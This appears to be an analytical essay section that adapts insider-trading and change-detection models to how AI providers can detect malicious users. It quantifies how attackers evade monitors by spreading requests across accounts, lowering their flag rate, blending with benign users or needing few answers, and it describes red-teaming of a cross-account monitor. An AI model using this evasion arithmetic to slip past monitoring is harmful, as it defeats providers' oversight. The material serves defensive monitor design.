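All these limits are loose for a provider looking for one user in 100,000, and good performance at a loose limit may not carry over to a strict one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on agents in which monitors ranked cases by risk well but failed to give useful first warnings when false alarms had to be rare.

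### Requests that come in clusters

Multiplying the ratios for separate requests is valid only if, for a given type of user, one flag makes another no more likely. This is rarely true, because people often send several requests about the same project. A novelist writing about a bank robbery may send ten requests about alarms and safes in an afternoon. Suppose the classifier flags either all ten or none, depending on the subject. The ten flags then carry no more information than one, so their joint likelihood ratio is still 3. A provider that treats them as independent will calculate a ratio of 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. It will then estimate a 37% probability that the novelist is malicious, when the correct figure is about 0.003%.

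An e-process doesn't protect against this mistake, because the bets are fair only if a benign user's next request still has a 1% chance of a flag, given everything the user has done so far. If that chance rises to 50% once the subject has come up, the gambler's money nearly doubles on average with each request.

The provider can also create clusters of flags by refusing requests. Users often rephrase a refused request and try again, and the classifier may flag each attempt. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat the whole interaction as one dependent process, partly because users adapt to the answers they get.

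The exact solution is to use the likelihood ratio of each request given all the earlier ones. The log ratios can then be added correctly, however strongly the requests depend on each other. But the provider has to know how benign and malicious users each tend to continue a given history, and estimating that takes far more data than estimating two flag rates.

A simpler correction is for the provider to count each project only once, much as Jung and colleagues counted only a computer's first attempt at each address. If every project in the example consisted of ten requests that the classifier treated alike, reaching even odds would take 875 projects, or 8,750 requests. The provider could also raise the threshold. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) gives an approximate formula for a related test, based on how strongly each observation correlates with later ones. If the correlation is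 0.5 between neighbors and halves with each further step, the threshold should be about 1.7 times as high. But the correlation is difficult to estimate.

*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar shortcut in a system that questions AI agents on a social network to find their hidden aims. The system treats an agent's answers as independent, although they come from the same agent, and gives each one less weight than Bayes' rule would.

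### Guessed rates and mixed groups

The base rate is also a guess, but errors in it have a fairly small effect on the result. If one user in 10,000 is malicious instead of one in 100,000, reaching even odds takes about 700 requests instead of 875. Errors in the flag rates matter much more. The table shows their effect when the provider assumes rates of 1% and 3% but a user's true rate is different.

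| Share of the user's requests flagged | Average change in log odds per request | Requests needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.009 | Never, on average |
| 1.82% | 0 | Never, on average |
| 2% | +0.002 | About 5,800 |
| 3% | +0.013 | About 875 |
| 5% | +0.036 | About 320 |
| 10% | +0.091 | About 130 |

A malicious user with a flag rate below 1.82% looks more innocent with every request, even without trying to hide. A penetration tester with a 5% flag rate reaches even odds of being judged malicious after about 320 requests, well before the average attacker does.

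Errors like these are likely because "malicious" and "benign" each cover very different kinds of people. Suppose half of the malicious users write malware and have a flag rate of 5%, while the other half run romance scams and have a flag rate of only 1%, because the classifier treats affectionate messages as harmless. The average is still 3%, but the sum catches the malware writers fairly quickly and never catches the scammers, however many requests they send.

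A provider can keep a separate sum for each aim. Al-Lawati and colleagues do this with five categories, one for ordinary participation and four for hidden aims such as promoting a product or extracting passwords. Their system estimates a probability for each category from the agent's post, then asks up to three questions and updates the probabilities after each answer. It scored 0.736 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and beat the best alternative by 22%. It scored 0.684 on unfamiliar kinds of cases. The system puts an agent whose aim is not on the list in whichever category fits best, so a new kind of attack could pass as ordinary participation.

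In the betting version, the gambler divides the opening dollar among the possible aims. With ten aims and ten cents on each, the bet on the correct aim has to grow ten times as much to reach the same threshold. At the growth rate in the running example, this takes about 175 more requests, a modest delay for covering ten kinds of attack.

Variety among benign users is harder to deal with. For the limit on false alarms to apply to everyone, Ramdas and colleagues require the bets to be unprofitable against every kind of user the benign hypothesis covers. If some penetration testers send exactly the same requests as attackers, any bet that makes money from the attackers also makes money from the testers. The provider then has to accept more false alarms among testers or find other evidence, such as proof of employment.

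### Users who change purpose

An account can be harmless for years before its owner turns to fraud or a thief steals the password. The running sum is slow to detect this change, because the long innocent history counts in the attacker's favor. After 1,000 ordinary requests, a benign user's log odds have fallen by about another 9.2, to −20.7. If the account then turned malicious, the sum would take about 1,575 more requests to reach even odds, instead of 875. Wald's test does worse, because it may have already cleared the user and ended.

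*Change detection* deals with this by looking for the moment when a stream of observations starts to behave differently. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954. It uses the same log likelihood ratios as the running sum but never lets the score fall below zero:

**new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + log likelihood ratio of the request)**

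The score starts at zero, and the provider raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 11.5, a user who turns malicious after 1,000 innocent requests sets off an alarm after roughly 875 more requests, or slightly fewer, because the innocent requests cannot push the score below zero. The method works the same way for a stolen account.

CUSUM protects against false alarms less strongly than an e-process does. It repeatedly resets each user's score, so every benign user will eventually set off an alarm. The provider can control only the average number of requests before that happens, called the average run length to false alarm. With a threshold of 11.5, this average is at least 100,000 requests, or more than 13 years for someone who sends 20 a day.

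According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay in detecting a change is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same standard, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). Both results assume that the observer knows the distribution of the observations before and after the change.

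That knowledge is hard to get for conversations with AI models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used CUSUM to detect declining answer quality in long dialogues, a different task from detecting malice but one with the same difficulty. The researchers developed their detection rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 declining dialogues on one and 1 of 18 on the other. The decline had also begun at the first turn, so there was no earlier period to use as a baseline. Similarly, a provider that compares users only with their own past will miss anyone who was malicious from the start.

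*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes comparing each stage of a conversation with the purpose the user stated at the beginning. It treats a large difference as a weak signal, which adds to an overall risk score but never triggers action by itself. The signal has to be weak because honest users often change direction. For example, a programmer who moves to a security team will suddenly start asking about exploits, even though their intentions are as good as before.

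AI models have trouble following such changes. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ordinary tasks in which the user revised or withdrew instructions. The models solved significantly fewer of these tasks than when they received the same final task in a single message. A monitor built on a language model might therefore keep judging a user by a goal the user has dropped.

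### Accounts with several users

Sharing an account can hide an attacker. Suppose ten employees use one company account equally often, and one of them is malicious. The classifier flags 3% of that person's requests and 1% of everyone else's, so the rate for the account is 1.2%. The sum rises only when the rate is above 1.82%, so it falls and the account looks more innocent every day. Two honest colleagues are enough to keep the sum falling. CUSUM doesn't solve this, because the colleagues' harmless requests keep lowering the score toward zero.

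Sharing can also make innocent people look guilty. Of the 33 false alarms at Jung and colleagues' larger laboratory, 29 came from web crawlers, which visit sites automatically, and from proxies, which pass on traffic for many people. Jung and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence before blocking such addresses, or lifting the block after a while, since a proxy usually carries legitimate traffic as well. If the provider kept a separate sum for each employee, the company's attacker would reach even odds after about 875 of their own requests, but the provider would first have to know which employee sent each request.

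## Deciding which requests come from the same person

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, trading is anonymous, so a dealer cannot tell which orders come from the same person. But many real dealers know who is trading, and their experience is a better guide for an AI provider.

### Exchanges and brokers

The currency firm LMAX runs both kinds of market. On LMAX Exchange, people trade through a shared list of orders without learning who is on the other side. LMAX Broker deals with clients it can identify, so it can compare each new trade with everything that client did before.

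A broker can also charge its clients different prices, which a dealer in an anonymous market can't do. *A Simple Strategy to Deal with Toxic Flow* (Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2025) models a broker who quotes one price to informed clients and another to uninformed ones. The broker must first sort its clients into these two groups, which Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt concede is arguably the "least straightforward" step.

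An AI provider resembles the broker more than the anonymous dealer. Requests usually arrive through an account, and the provider can look up that account's past requests. It can also treat accounts differently, as OpenAI does when it gives some users wider access. But if new accounts are easy to open, an attacker can switch to one with no history whenever he wants.

### Toxic trades in the currency market

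*Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) measures how much a broker gains from knowing its clients. It studies 462,023 euro-dollar trades that six clients made with LMAX Broker from 28 June to 21 October 2022. One client made about two thirds of them.

They call a trade toxic if the client could have reversed it at a profit within a set number of seconds. Suppose a client buys euros at $1.0502 while the best bid is $1.0500. If the best bid rises above $1.0502 in the next 30 seconds, the client could sell the euros back for a gain, so the trade is toxic at a 30-second horizon. The trade counts as toxic whether or not the client sold, or knew anything when buying.

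So the broker can label every trade within seconds, without guessing at anyone's motives. The drawback is that luck alone makes many trades toxic. If the exchange rate wanders at random, it will sooner or later move by more than the spread in the client's favor. Cartea and colleagues give a formula for how often this happens within G seconds:

**probability of a toxic trade = 2 × [1 − Φ(s/(σ√G))]**

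s is the spread, σ is the typical price move in one second, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The last column of the table shows the formula's predictions when s/σ is chosen to match the actual rate at 10 seconds.

| Horizon | Toxic trades, all clients | Range across the six clients | Random price movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.6% | 3.4% to 8.3% | 0.6% |
| 10 seconds | 38.2% | 30.7% to 42.4% | 38.2% (matched) |
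| 30 seconds | 58.4% | 50.1% to 63.0% | 61% |
| 60 seconds | 69.0% | 62.2% to 73.1% | 72% |

At 30 and 60 seconds, the actual rates are close to what random movements would produce, so a toxic trade at those horizons is weak evidence that the client knew something. At one second, the actual rate is more than ten times the rate the formula predicts. Some clients may have been trading just ahead of price changes, although exchange rates also jump in ways the formula leaves out.

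### The value of knowing the client

For each trade, the broker has to decide whether to keep it and bear the risk or pass it on to the exchange, so it needs to estimate the probability that the trade will be toxic. Cartea and colleagues trained a neural network to do this from 183 measurements available at the time of the trade. Most describe recent prices and activity in the market. Others describe the client, including their cash, currency holdings and share of past trades that were toxic. They first trained the network on about a month of data, then updated it as the outcome of each new trade became known.

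Each method's AUC is the chance that it gives a random toxic trade a higher score than a random benign one, so guessing scores 0.5. At a 30-second horizon, the network averaged 0.625. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.568, and logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, scored 0.500. A running average of past toxicity also scored close to 0.5.

An AUC of 0.625 is modest but was still useful to the broker. In simulations on historical data, the broker earned more from the trades it kept when it used the network's predictions than when it used any other method, at every horizon tested. On a typical trade of €2,000, the broker would lose about 14 cents if the trade was toxic and gain about 16 cents if it wasn't, so a small improvement in sorting could add up over hundreds of thousands of trades.

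The network did much worse without information about the client. For the largest client, its ability to predict toxic trades fell by close to 20%. But a single network for all six clients generally did better than a separate network for each, except for the largest client, who had by far the most data. In another test, a network trained on 100 clients without identifying information did better on average than separate networks that had such information about the six. Knowing who is trading therefore helps a broker predict toxic trades, but training a separate network for each client can hurt its predictions more than that knowledge helps.

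An AI provider has the same reason to train one classifier on all its users, with each user's history as an input. Most accounts send too few requests to train a separate model for each, and hardly any have a confirmed case of misuse to learn from.

### Judging the person or the trade

The running average performs poorly because it pools the trades of all the clients. At a 30-second horizon, it gives every new trade a score of about 58%, whoever made it, and a score that hardly varies can't separate toxic trades from benign ones. Its poor performance therefore doesn't show that a client's record is useless. Cartea and colleagues say that this benchmark reflects a common industry practice of treating toxicity as an attribute of the client, but an average over all clients is a poor test of that practice. When they gave each client a separate average, the predictions improved.

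However, the improvement could not have been large. Over the whole period, the six clients' toxicity rates at 30 seconds differed by only 13 percentage points. Judging by the published rates and trade counts, a broker that knew only each client's exact rate would reach an AUC of about 0.53, well below the network's 0.625.

Individual clients can differ much more on a single day. On 8 July 2022, one LMAX Broker client could have reversed more than half of his trades at a profit in under half a second. Another client's typical trade remained unprofitable to reverse throughout the first ten seconds. Over the full period, none of the six main clients had a toxicity rate above 8.3% at one second. The first client therefore either was not one of the six or had a very unusual day, which a long-run average would hide.

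Cartea and colleagues conclude that a broker should estimate the risk of each trade instead of classifying clients as informed or uninformed, because informed clients also trade for ordinary reasons and uninformed clients are sometimes lucky. The client's history is still a useful input to the estimate.

The same approach makes sense for an AI provider. Attackers also make harmless requests, and a provider that labeled a penetration tester malicious would refuse even their routine questions. But the 0.53 figure doesn't apply to AI users, who probably differ from one another far more than six currency traders do. If a handful of accounts send most of the harmful requests, an account's record could be very informative.

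The provider's main disadvantage is having no equivalent of the 30-second label. The broker in this study learned the outcome of each of nearly half a million trades within about a minute, whereas a provider seldom finds out what a user did with an answer. It can ask experts to judge what the answer would make possible, as Linder and colleagues propose, but a classifier trained on those judgments will also learn the experts' mistakes.

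### Splitting one person and merging several

A provider can link requests through accounts, payment cards, devices, network addresses and membership of an organization. None of these signals matches a person exactly. One person may use different accounts at work and at home, and a family may share a laptop and a credit card.

Investigators therefore combine several signals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns of *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The company attributed each campaign to a particular AI lab by using network addresses, data about the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

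When a provider groups requests, it can mistakenly split one person into several or merge several people into one. Splitting makes an attacker harder to detect. In the running example, an attacker reaches even odds of malice after about 875 requests. If the attacker spreads those requests equally over ten accounts and the provider judges each account separately, the odds against malice will still be about 32,000 to 1 for every account.

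Merging different people's requests can make innocent people look guilty. If the provider mistakes ten penetration testers with a 5% flag rate for one person, it will reach even odds of malicious intent after 32 requests from each tester, instead of about 320. Merging can also protect an attacker, as in the company account shared by ten employees.

Grouping requests by subject can also make innocent traffic look like the work of one malicious person. Suppose benign users send a million requests a day, spread evenly over 500 subjects, and the classifier flags 1% of them. Each subject then has 20 flagged requests. A provider that treated those 20 as the complete record of one person would calculate a likelihood ratio of 3 to the twentieth power, or about 3.5 billion, which would overwhelm any reasonable prior. The calculation is wrong because it omits the 1,980 unflagged requests on the same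 subject, which together outweigh the flags. A provider that searches everyone's traffic for suspicious requests on a common theme will always find some, so it needs to know how many to expect from innocent users.

### A monitor that searches across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for split tasks whose parts arrive through different accounts. It doesn't try to establish who owns each account. Instead, it looks for related activity in four steps:

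1. A language model reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second model turns the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing group of conversations, or *cluster*. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. A cluster can include conversations from any number of accounts.
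4. If the evidence is strong enough, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together with the new one, and decides whether to refuse the new request.

The fourth step happens if the new conversation's own score is high but still too low for an immediate refusal, or if the cluster contains enough suspicious conversations from other sessions and their combined score is above a threshold. Several moderate warnings can therefore lead to a review even if none of them would do so alone. The monitor removes duplicates first, so that one repeated text doesn't count many times.

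The reviewing model has instructions to treat the scores as hints and to give more weight to a pattern that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one. It reads the evidence instead of multiplying likelihood ratios, so it doesn't automatically turn 20 flags into odds of billions to one. But its answer isn't a calibrated probability, so a provider can't simply combine it with a base rate using Bayes' rule.

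The monitor has to be fast because it must act before the model answers. Comparing a new conversation with a limited number of cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Brown and colleagues report almost no extra delay for about 99% of traffic. Most of the remaining 1% waits for the second language model.

They tested the monitor by hiding attacks in a simulated stream of benign conversations, most of which involved AI agents doing ordinary programming or web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. They compared it with a standard monitor that judged each conversation alone. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so either might do better with a current model.

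| Benign conversations per harmful one | Recall across accounts | False positive rate | Recall of standard monitor | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100, strict setting | 66% | 1.5% | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100, looser setting | 85% | 4.3% | 85% | 9.0% |

The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, the measure of the slowest detections fell from 37 harmful steps to 25. Part of this gain comes from catching more campaigns, because a missed campaign was counted as if detecting it had taken the whole length of the attack. In that comparison, the new monitor had a recall of 85%, against 68% for the standard one.

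Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. In the table, a recall of about 85% came with more false positives at 100 benign conversations per harmful one than at 10, but the rows use different false positive rates, so they don't measure the narrowing directly. A likely reason for the narrowing is that each cluster collects more suspicious-looking conversations from innocent people as traffic grows.

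A real service would probably have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. If the ratio were 100,000 to 1, a false positive rate of 1.5% would mean refusing about 1,500 benign conversations for every harmful one. The rate could also be higher among security professionals, since the benign stream consisted mostly of other kinds of work. The test policy was also deliberately strict and treated exercises from hacking competitions as forbidden.

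Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. Their attempts gave better evidence for searching across accounts, because the monitor became more likely to flag a harmful request as related activity built up in other sessions. Extra text within a single conversation helped at first but soon stopped making a difference. A monitor that checks only one user's history would miss the evidence in other people's accounts.

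The testers also found that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues changed how the monitor selects evidence. They say the final version helps against distributed misuse but does not solve it.

### Ordinary users who look coordinated

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to group requests without any account information. It trains one model to place the parts of a harmful task close together, even when they concern different subjects. This training can make innocent people with related interests look like a team of attackers, so a second model without it checks for ordinary similarity of topic and holds back some of the alarms. On harmful tasks absent from the training data, the system had a recall above 76% and a false positive rate below 0.2%. Brown and colleagues used a different test, so TwinGate's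 lower false positive rate doesn't prove that its method is better.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines how often ordinary users appear to be working together. It concerns distillation, which in one case that Anthropic reported involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Khilar added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real conversations from a public chat log, then looked for groups of accounts whose subjects of conversation were unusual in the same way.

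Khilar finds that a monitor can pick out a campaign only when no group of ordinary users looks more unusual that week. Students with the same homework deadline can form such a group, and so can a company whose software sends similar prompts from several accounts. If a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like the campaign in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, then:

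**highest possible recall = α/π**

For example, if such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts a false alarm in one week out of 100, the provider can detect the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. A better classifier can't raise this limit, because the group and the campaign behave the same way.

When campaigns drew their questions from standard datasets and made no effort to blend in, Khilar's monitor detected them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost none. But the campaign's 50 accounts made up at least 14% of accounts in these tests. When the share was 2.5% or less, no method combined useful recall with an acceptable false alarm rate. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%.

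The monitor also raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when a harmless group worked through a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, about as often as it did for distillation. A customer comparing AI models might do the same thing. The provider would correctly conclude that the accounts belonged together but misjudge their purpose, so even perfect linkage would not establish intent.

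Content is more useful when the provider already has some reliable links. In one test, Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if payment or network records had exposed them. The monitor then looked for accounts with similar patterns and identified 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. This is a best case, because Khilar also gave the monitor the number of accounts to look for and set its thresholds with hindsight.

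*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can't provide strong protection while wrongly blocking few requests unless it can reliably link requests from the same person or has some other evidence or control beyond the requests themselves. A broker already has some of that evidence because it knows which client is trading before it sees the order. An AI provider may have to ask for it through identity checks, which reduce users' privacy.

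## How informed traders hide among ordinary ones, and what that does to detection

A provider can verify a customer's identity, but the customer can still disguise what he wants. The calculations so far mostly leave this out. Glosten and Milgrom's informed traders wait for a random turn and trade one unit, and the malicious users in the running example set off the classifier 3% of the time whatever the provider does. Real informed traders choose how much to trade and when, and they know dealers are trying to learn from their orders. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) provides the standard model of that choice.

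### Kyle's insider

The simplest version has one round of trading. A share's value is normally distributed around a known starting price, p₀, with standard deviation σ. One insider knows the exact value. The uninformed traders' orders add up to a random number of shares with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The dealer sees only the sum of all orders, including the insider's, and competition forces the dealer to set the price equal to the share's expected value given that sum.

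Kyle finds a single equilibrium in which both sides follow straight-line rules:

**insider's order = β × (value − p₀)**

**price = p₀ + λ × total order**

β is the insider's trading intensity, and λ is the price impact of each share ordered. If the insider buys x shares, the expected price rises by λx on all of them, so the expected profit is (value − p₀ − λx) × x. This is largest when x is (value − p₀)/(2λ), which means that β = 1/(2λ). The dealer has to judge how much of a typical total comes from the insider, and the answer is λ = βσ²/(β²σ² + σᵤ²). Only one pair of positive numbers satisfies both equations:

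**β = σᵤ/σ**

**λ = σ/(2σᵤ)**

Suppose the starting price is $100, σ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares. Then β is 100 shares per dollar and λ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows that the share is worth $110 buys 1,000 shares at an expected price of $105, for an expected profit of $5,000. Buying 2,000 would raise the expected price to $110 and leave no expected profit.

Seeing the total order halves the variance of the dealer's estimate, here from 100 to 50, whatever the values of σ and σᵤ. If uninformed trading doubles, the insider doubles his order to 2,000 shares, the dealer halves λ, and the expected price is still $105. The dealer learns as much as before, but the insider's expected profit rises to $10,000. Averaged over all possible values of the share, the insider's profit is σσᵤ/2, so it grows in proportion to the amount of uninformed trading that hides his orders.

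In a single round of trading, the insider is fairly conspicuous because his order doubles the variance of the total order flow. He does better by spreading his trades over time. In Kyle's continuous version, the price incorporates his private information at a constant rate and fully reflects it by the end of trading, and he earns exactly twice as much as in a single round. The total order flow then has the same distribution as uninformed trading alone, a standard result that *Financial equilibrium with asymmetric information and random horizon* (2016) extends to a market where nobody knows when the news will come out. The dealer in these models assumes an insider is present. A dealer who instead tested for one using only the total order flow would get a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

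Unlike the uninformed traders' trades, the insider's are correlated from one moment to the next, so the combined trades lean toward the true value. A dealer can see this pattern once the news is public, but an AI provider can rarely make a similar check afterward.

Some evidence suggests that real insiders behave this way. In *Becker Meets Kyle*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta studied people prosecuted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and found that these insiders adjusted the size and timing of their trades to market conditions and to the value of their information. Their age, gender and profession mattered less.

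### Choosing the same order size

Kyle's dealer cannot see individual orders, but the dealers in Easley and O'Hara's *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (1987) can, and they set a different price for each order size. Uninformed traders want either a small or a large order for reasons of their own. Informed traders want to trade as much as possible at any given price, so dealers are suspicious of large orders and charge more for them. Informed traders therefore have to choose between a large order at a worse price and a small one at a better price.

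In a *separating* equilibrium, informed traders place only large orders, and small ones carry no spread at all. In a *pooling* equilibrium, they place some of each. Suppose that good and bad news are equally likely, and that uninformed traders are as likely to buy as to sell. If a share α of trades comes from informed traders and a share f of uninformed buyers want the large size, the informed buyers separate when:

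**large order ÷ small order ≥ 1 + α/[(1 − α) × f]**

Informed traders have more reason to hide behind small orders when few uninformed traders place large ones, because a large order then attracts more suspicion. Hiding also means giving up the extra profit from a large trade, so it isn't worthwhile if large orders are common or big enough. For example, if 20% of trades are informed and half of uninformed buyers want the large size, informed buyers place only large orders when a large order is at least 1.5 times the size of a small one. If only 5% of uninformed buyers want the large size, a large order has to be at least six times the size of a small one.

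The equilibrium determines how much the dealer can learn from an order's size. In the second case, 5% of uninformed buyers want the large size. If informed buyers separated by always choosing the large size, a large purchase would be 20 times as probable from an informed buyer as from an uninformed one, and a small purchase would prove that the buyer was uninformed. But if large orders are only twice the size of small ones, informed buyers pool and choose the small size about 72% of the time. The likelihood ratio then falls to 5.5 for a large purchase and rises from 0 to 0.76 for a small one, so a small purchase is only weak evidence that the buyer is uninformed.

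Asking for a whole attack in one message is like placing a large order, and asking for one part is like placing a small one. On this reasoning, malicious users will ask for the whole attack openly if the complete answer is worth much more to them than the parts, or if many honest users ask for the same thing. They will blend in by asking for parts if few honest users ask for the whole attack and asking for it all at once gains them little.

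### Hiding when every trade is on record

American law requires a company's managers and large shareholders to report their trades in its shares. An insider who followed Kyle's rule would reveal what he knew with his first report. In the example above, a reported purchase of 1,000 shares would show that the share was worth $110.

Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, show that such an insider adds random amounts to his orders. He will sometimes sell a share he knows to be cheap. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, gives the formulas. In round t of T, the share of the order's variance that is deliberate noise is:

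**(T − t)/(T − t + 1)**

With ten rounds of trading, random noise makes up 90% of the variance of the insider's order in the first round, 50% in the ninth and none in the last, when he has no further secret to protect. In every round, the total variance of his order equals that of uninformed trading.

Vives explains that without disclosure, Kyle's insider has no reason to add noise. The dealer can't see his order separately and won't change its pricing rule in response, so noise would only move the order away from its most profitable size. Disclosure forces the insider to make wasted trades to hide his information. His profits fall, and prices reflect the truth sooner. With very frequent trading, Vives's formulas and Kyle's together imply that disclosure halves the insider's total profit.

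A provider that stores each account's history is closer to this setting than to Kyle's original one. The records make concealment harder but don't prevent it.

How much an insider hides also depends on what he expects to learn later. In *Kyle Meets Friedman*, Yan, Yang and colleagues model an insider who receives private information over time. They find that he treats it like income, saving some when he expects to receive less later. With two rounds of trading, their result implies that he adds noise in the first round only if he expects to learn less in the second. Otherwise he uses everything he knows immediately. By analogy, an attacker with one long project has more reason to hide than one who always has a new project coming.

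### Choosing when to trade

*Information in Securities Markets* (Back and Baruch, 2004) connects Kyle's model with Glosten and Milgrom's by letting a single informed trader in a Glosten-Milgrom market choose when to trade. In equilibrium, he randomizes between trading and waiting, so the dealer cannot predict when his orders will arrive, as Glosten and Milgrom assumed. He may sometimes trade against his own information, even though nobody discloses his trades.

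As uninformed orders become smaller and more frequent, this equilibrium approaches Kyle's. The spread is then about twice λ times the order size, because a purchase raises the price by λ per share and a sale lowers it by the same amount. *Point process bridges and weak convergence of insider trading models* later proved this convergence without some of Back and Baruch's assumptions.

A dealer can therefore keep using Bayes' rule against an informed trader who plans ahead. But the trader now chooses how often informed orders arrive, and he would choose a different rate if the dealer changed its prices.

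### A likelihood ratio that moves

The same is true of the flag rates in the running example, because malicious users can change their behavior once they know what the provider is looking for. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models this as a game. The defender chooses a classifier, weighing detected attacks against false alarms. The attacker chooses how the attack will look, weighing its benefit against the loss from being detected. Normal users behave randomly and don't respond to either player, like Kyle's uninformed traders. The classifier's accuracy depends on both players' choices, so nobody can measure it in advance from attacks made under a different classifier.

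Suppose malicious users become more careful and their flag rate falls from 3% to 2%, while benign users stay at 1%. A flag now has a likelihood ratio of 2 and an unflagged request has one of 98/99. A malicious user's average request changes the log odds by:

**0.02 × 0.6931 − 0.98 × 0.0102 = 0.0039**

Reaching even odds that a user is malicious, from a prior of one in 100,000, now takes about 2,940 requests, up from 875. A one-third drop in the malicious user's flag rate more than tripled the number of requests needed, because the evidence in each request shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between that rate and the rate for ordinary users.

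| Malicious users' flag rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Requests needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | About 875 |
| 2% | 2 | About 2,940 |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | About 10,500 |

These figures assume that the provider knows the new rate. Suppose instead that it tested its detector on last year's attackers and still gives each flag a ratio of 3. It would expect to wait for 875 requests but would actually wait for about 5,800. Retraining would reduce the wait only to 2,940.

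In Kyle's model, the insider profits from any increase in uninformed trading because the dealer sees only the total of all orders. This carries over badly to a provider that can link each user's requests, because unrelated requests from other people, such as recipe questions, don't hide an attacker. The attacker's cover comes from honest users whose own histories resemble an attack, such as penetration testers, and there are far fewer of those. If the provider can't link requests well, its position is closer to the dealer's, and the general volume of traffic again helps hide the attacker.

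### What hiding costs

A slower detector may still reduce harm, because hiding takes time and money and makes each request less useful. Suppose that a careful attacker with a 2% flag rate gets half as much out of each request as a careless one with a 3% rate, that both send 20 requests a day, and that the provider closes an account once the odds that it is malicious reach even. The careless attacker lasts about 44 days on average and the careful one about 147. The careful attacker does half as much harm per day but about 68% more in total before the account closes, because it sends more than three times as many requests. In this example, hiding reduces total harm only if it makes each request more than 70% less useful.

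Slowing an attacker down is more valuable when the opportunity won't last. A software flaw is useful only until somebody fixes it, just as an insider's tip is worthless after the announcement. Competition adds to the time pressure. Vives describes work by Holden and Subrahmanyam in which several insiders know the same fact and each tries to trade before the others. With frequent trading, the price reflects that fact almost immediately. Attackers racing to exploit the same flaw would have a similar reason to be less careful.

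In *Dynamic Deception*, Anderson and Smith (2013) analyze a more general game that includes insider-trading models. The informed player has limited resources, and rivals partly observe how intensely he acts, but he can obscure his actions at some expense. They calculate how long his advantage lasts. To make a similar calculation, an AI provider would need to know how expensive concealment is for attackers, which it can't observe directly.

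The best evidence that the risk of detection changes behavior comes from finance. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2024), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, collected more than 6,500 trades from 530 SEC investigations and examined two events that changed the risk of punishment. The first was a 2014 court ruling, known as Newman, that made it harder to convict people who traded on second-hand tips. These traders' volume rose by 30.8% of its standard deviation after the ruling. The second was the tenure of Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in New York known for pursuing insider trading. In his district, a normalized measure of informed traders' share of trading fell by 66.9%.

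Everyone in the sample had come under investigation, so the study has no direct evidence of how undetected insiders behave. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this makes their estimates too low, because a regulator that screens for unusual trading mostly catches people who ignore the risk. A provider's training examples probably have the same bias. If the 3% flag rate comes from users the provider has already caught, more careful attackers may have had a lower rate all along.

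Deterrence can also make the remaining offenders harder to detect. *Insider trading with penalties, entropy and quadratic BSDEs* (2023) adds penalties to Kyle's continuous model and finds that prices no longer reveal all of the insider's information by the end of trading. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta likewise found that prices absorbed less information in cases with high legal risk. In a market, less informative prices are a social harm to weigh against the benefits of enforcement. An AI provider would welcome less misuse, but it would also have fewer examples from which to learn what misuse looks like.

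### When a few answers are enough

Hiding is a burden mainly for people who need many answers. In the running example, with a likelihood ratio of 3 for each flag, a user would have to set off the classifier 11 times in a row to reach even odds of being malicious. Someone who needs only five answers doesn't have to hide from a monitor that adds up evidence, so the burden of hiding doesn't deter them. Even if the classifier flagged all five requests, the odds would still be more than 400 to 1 in favor of innocence.

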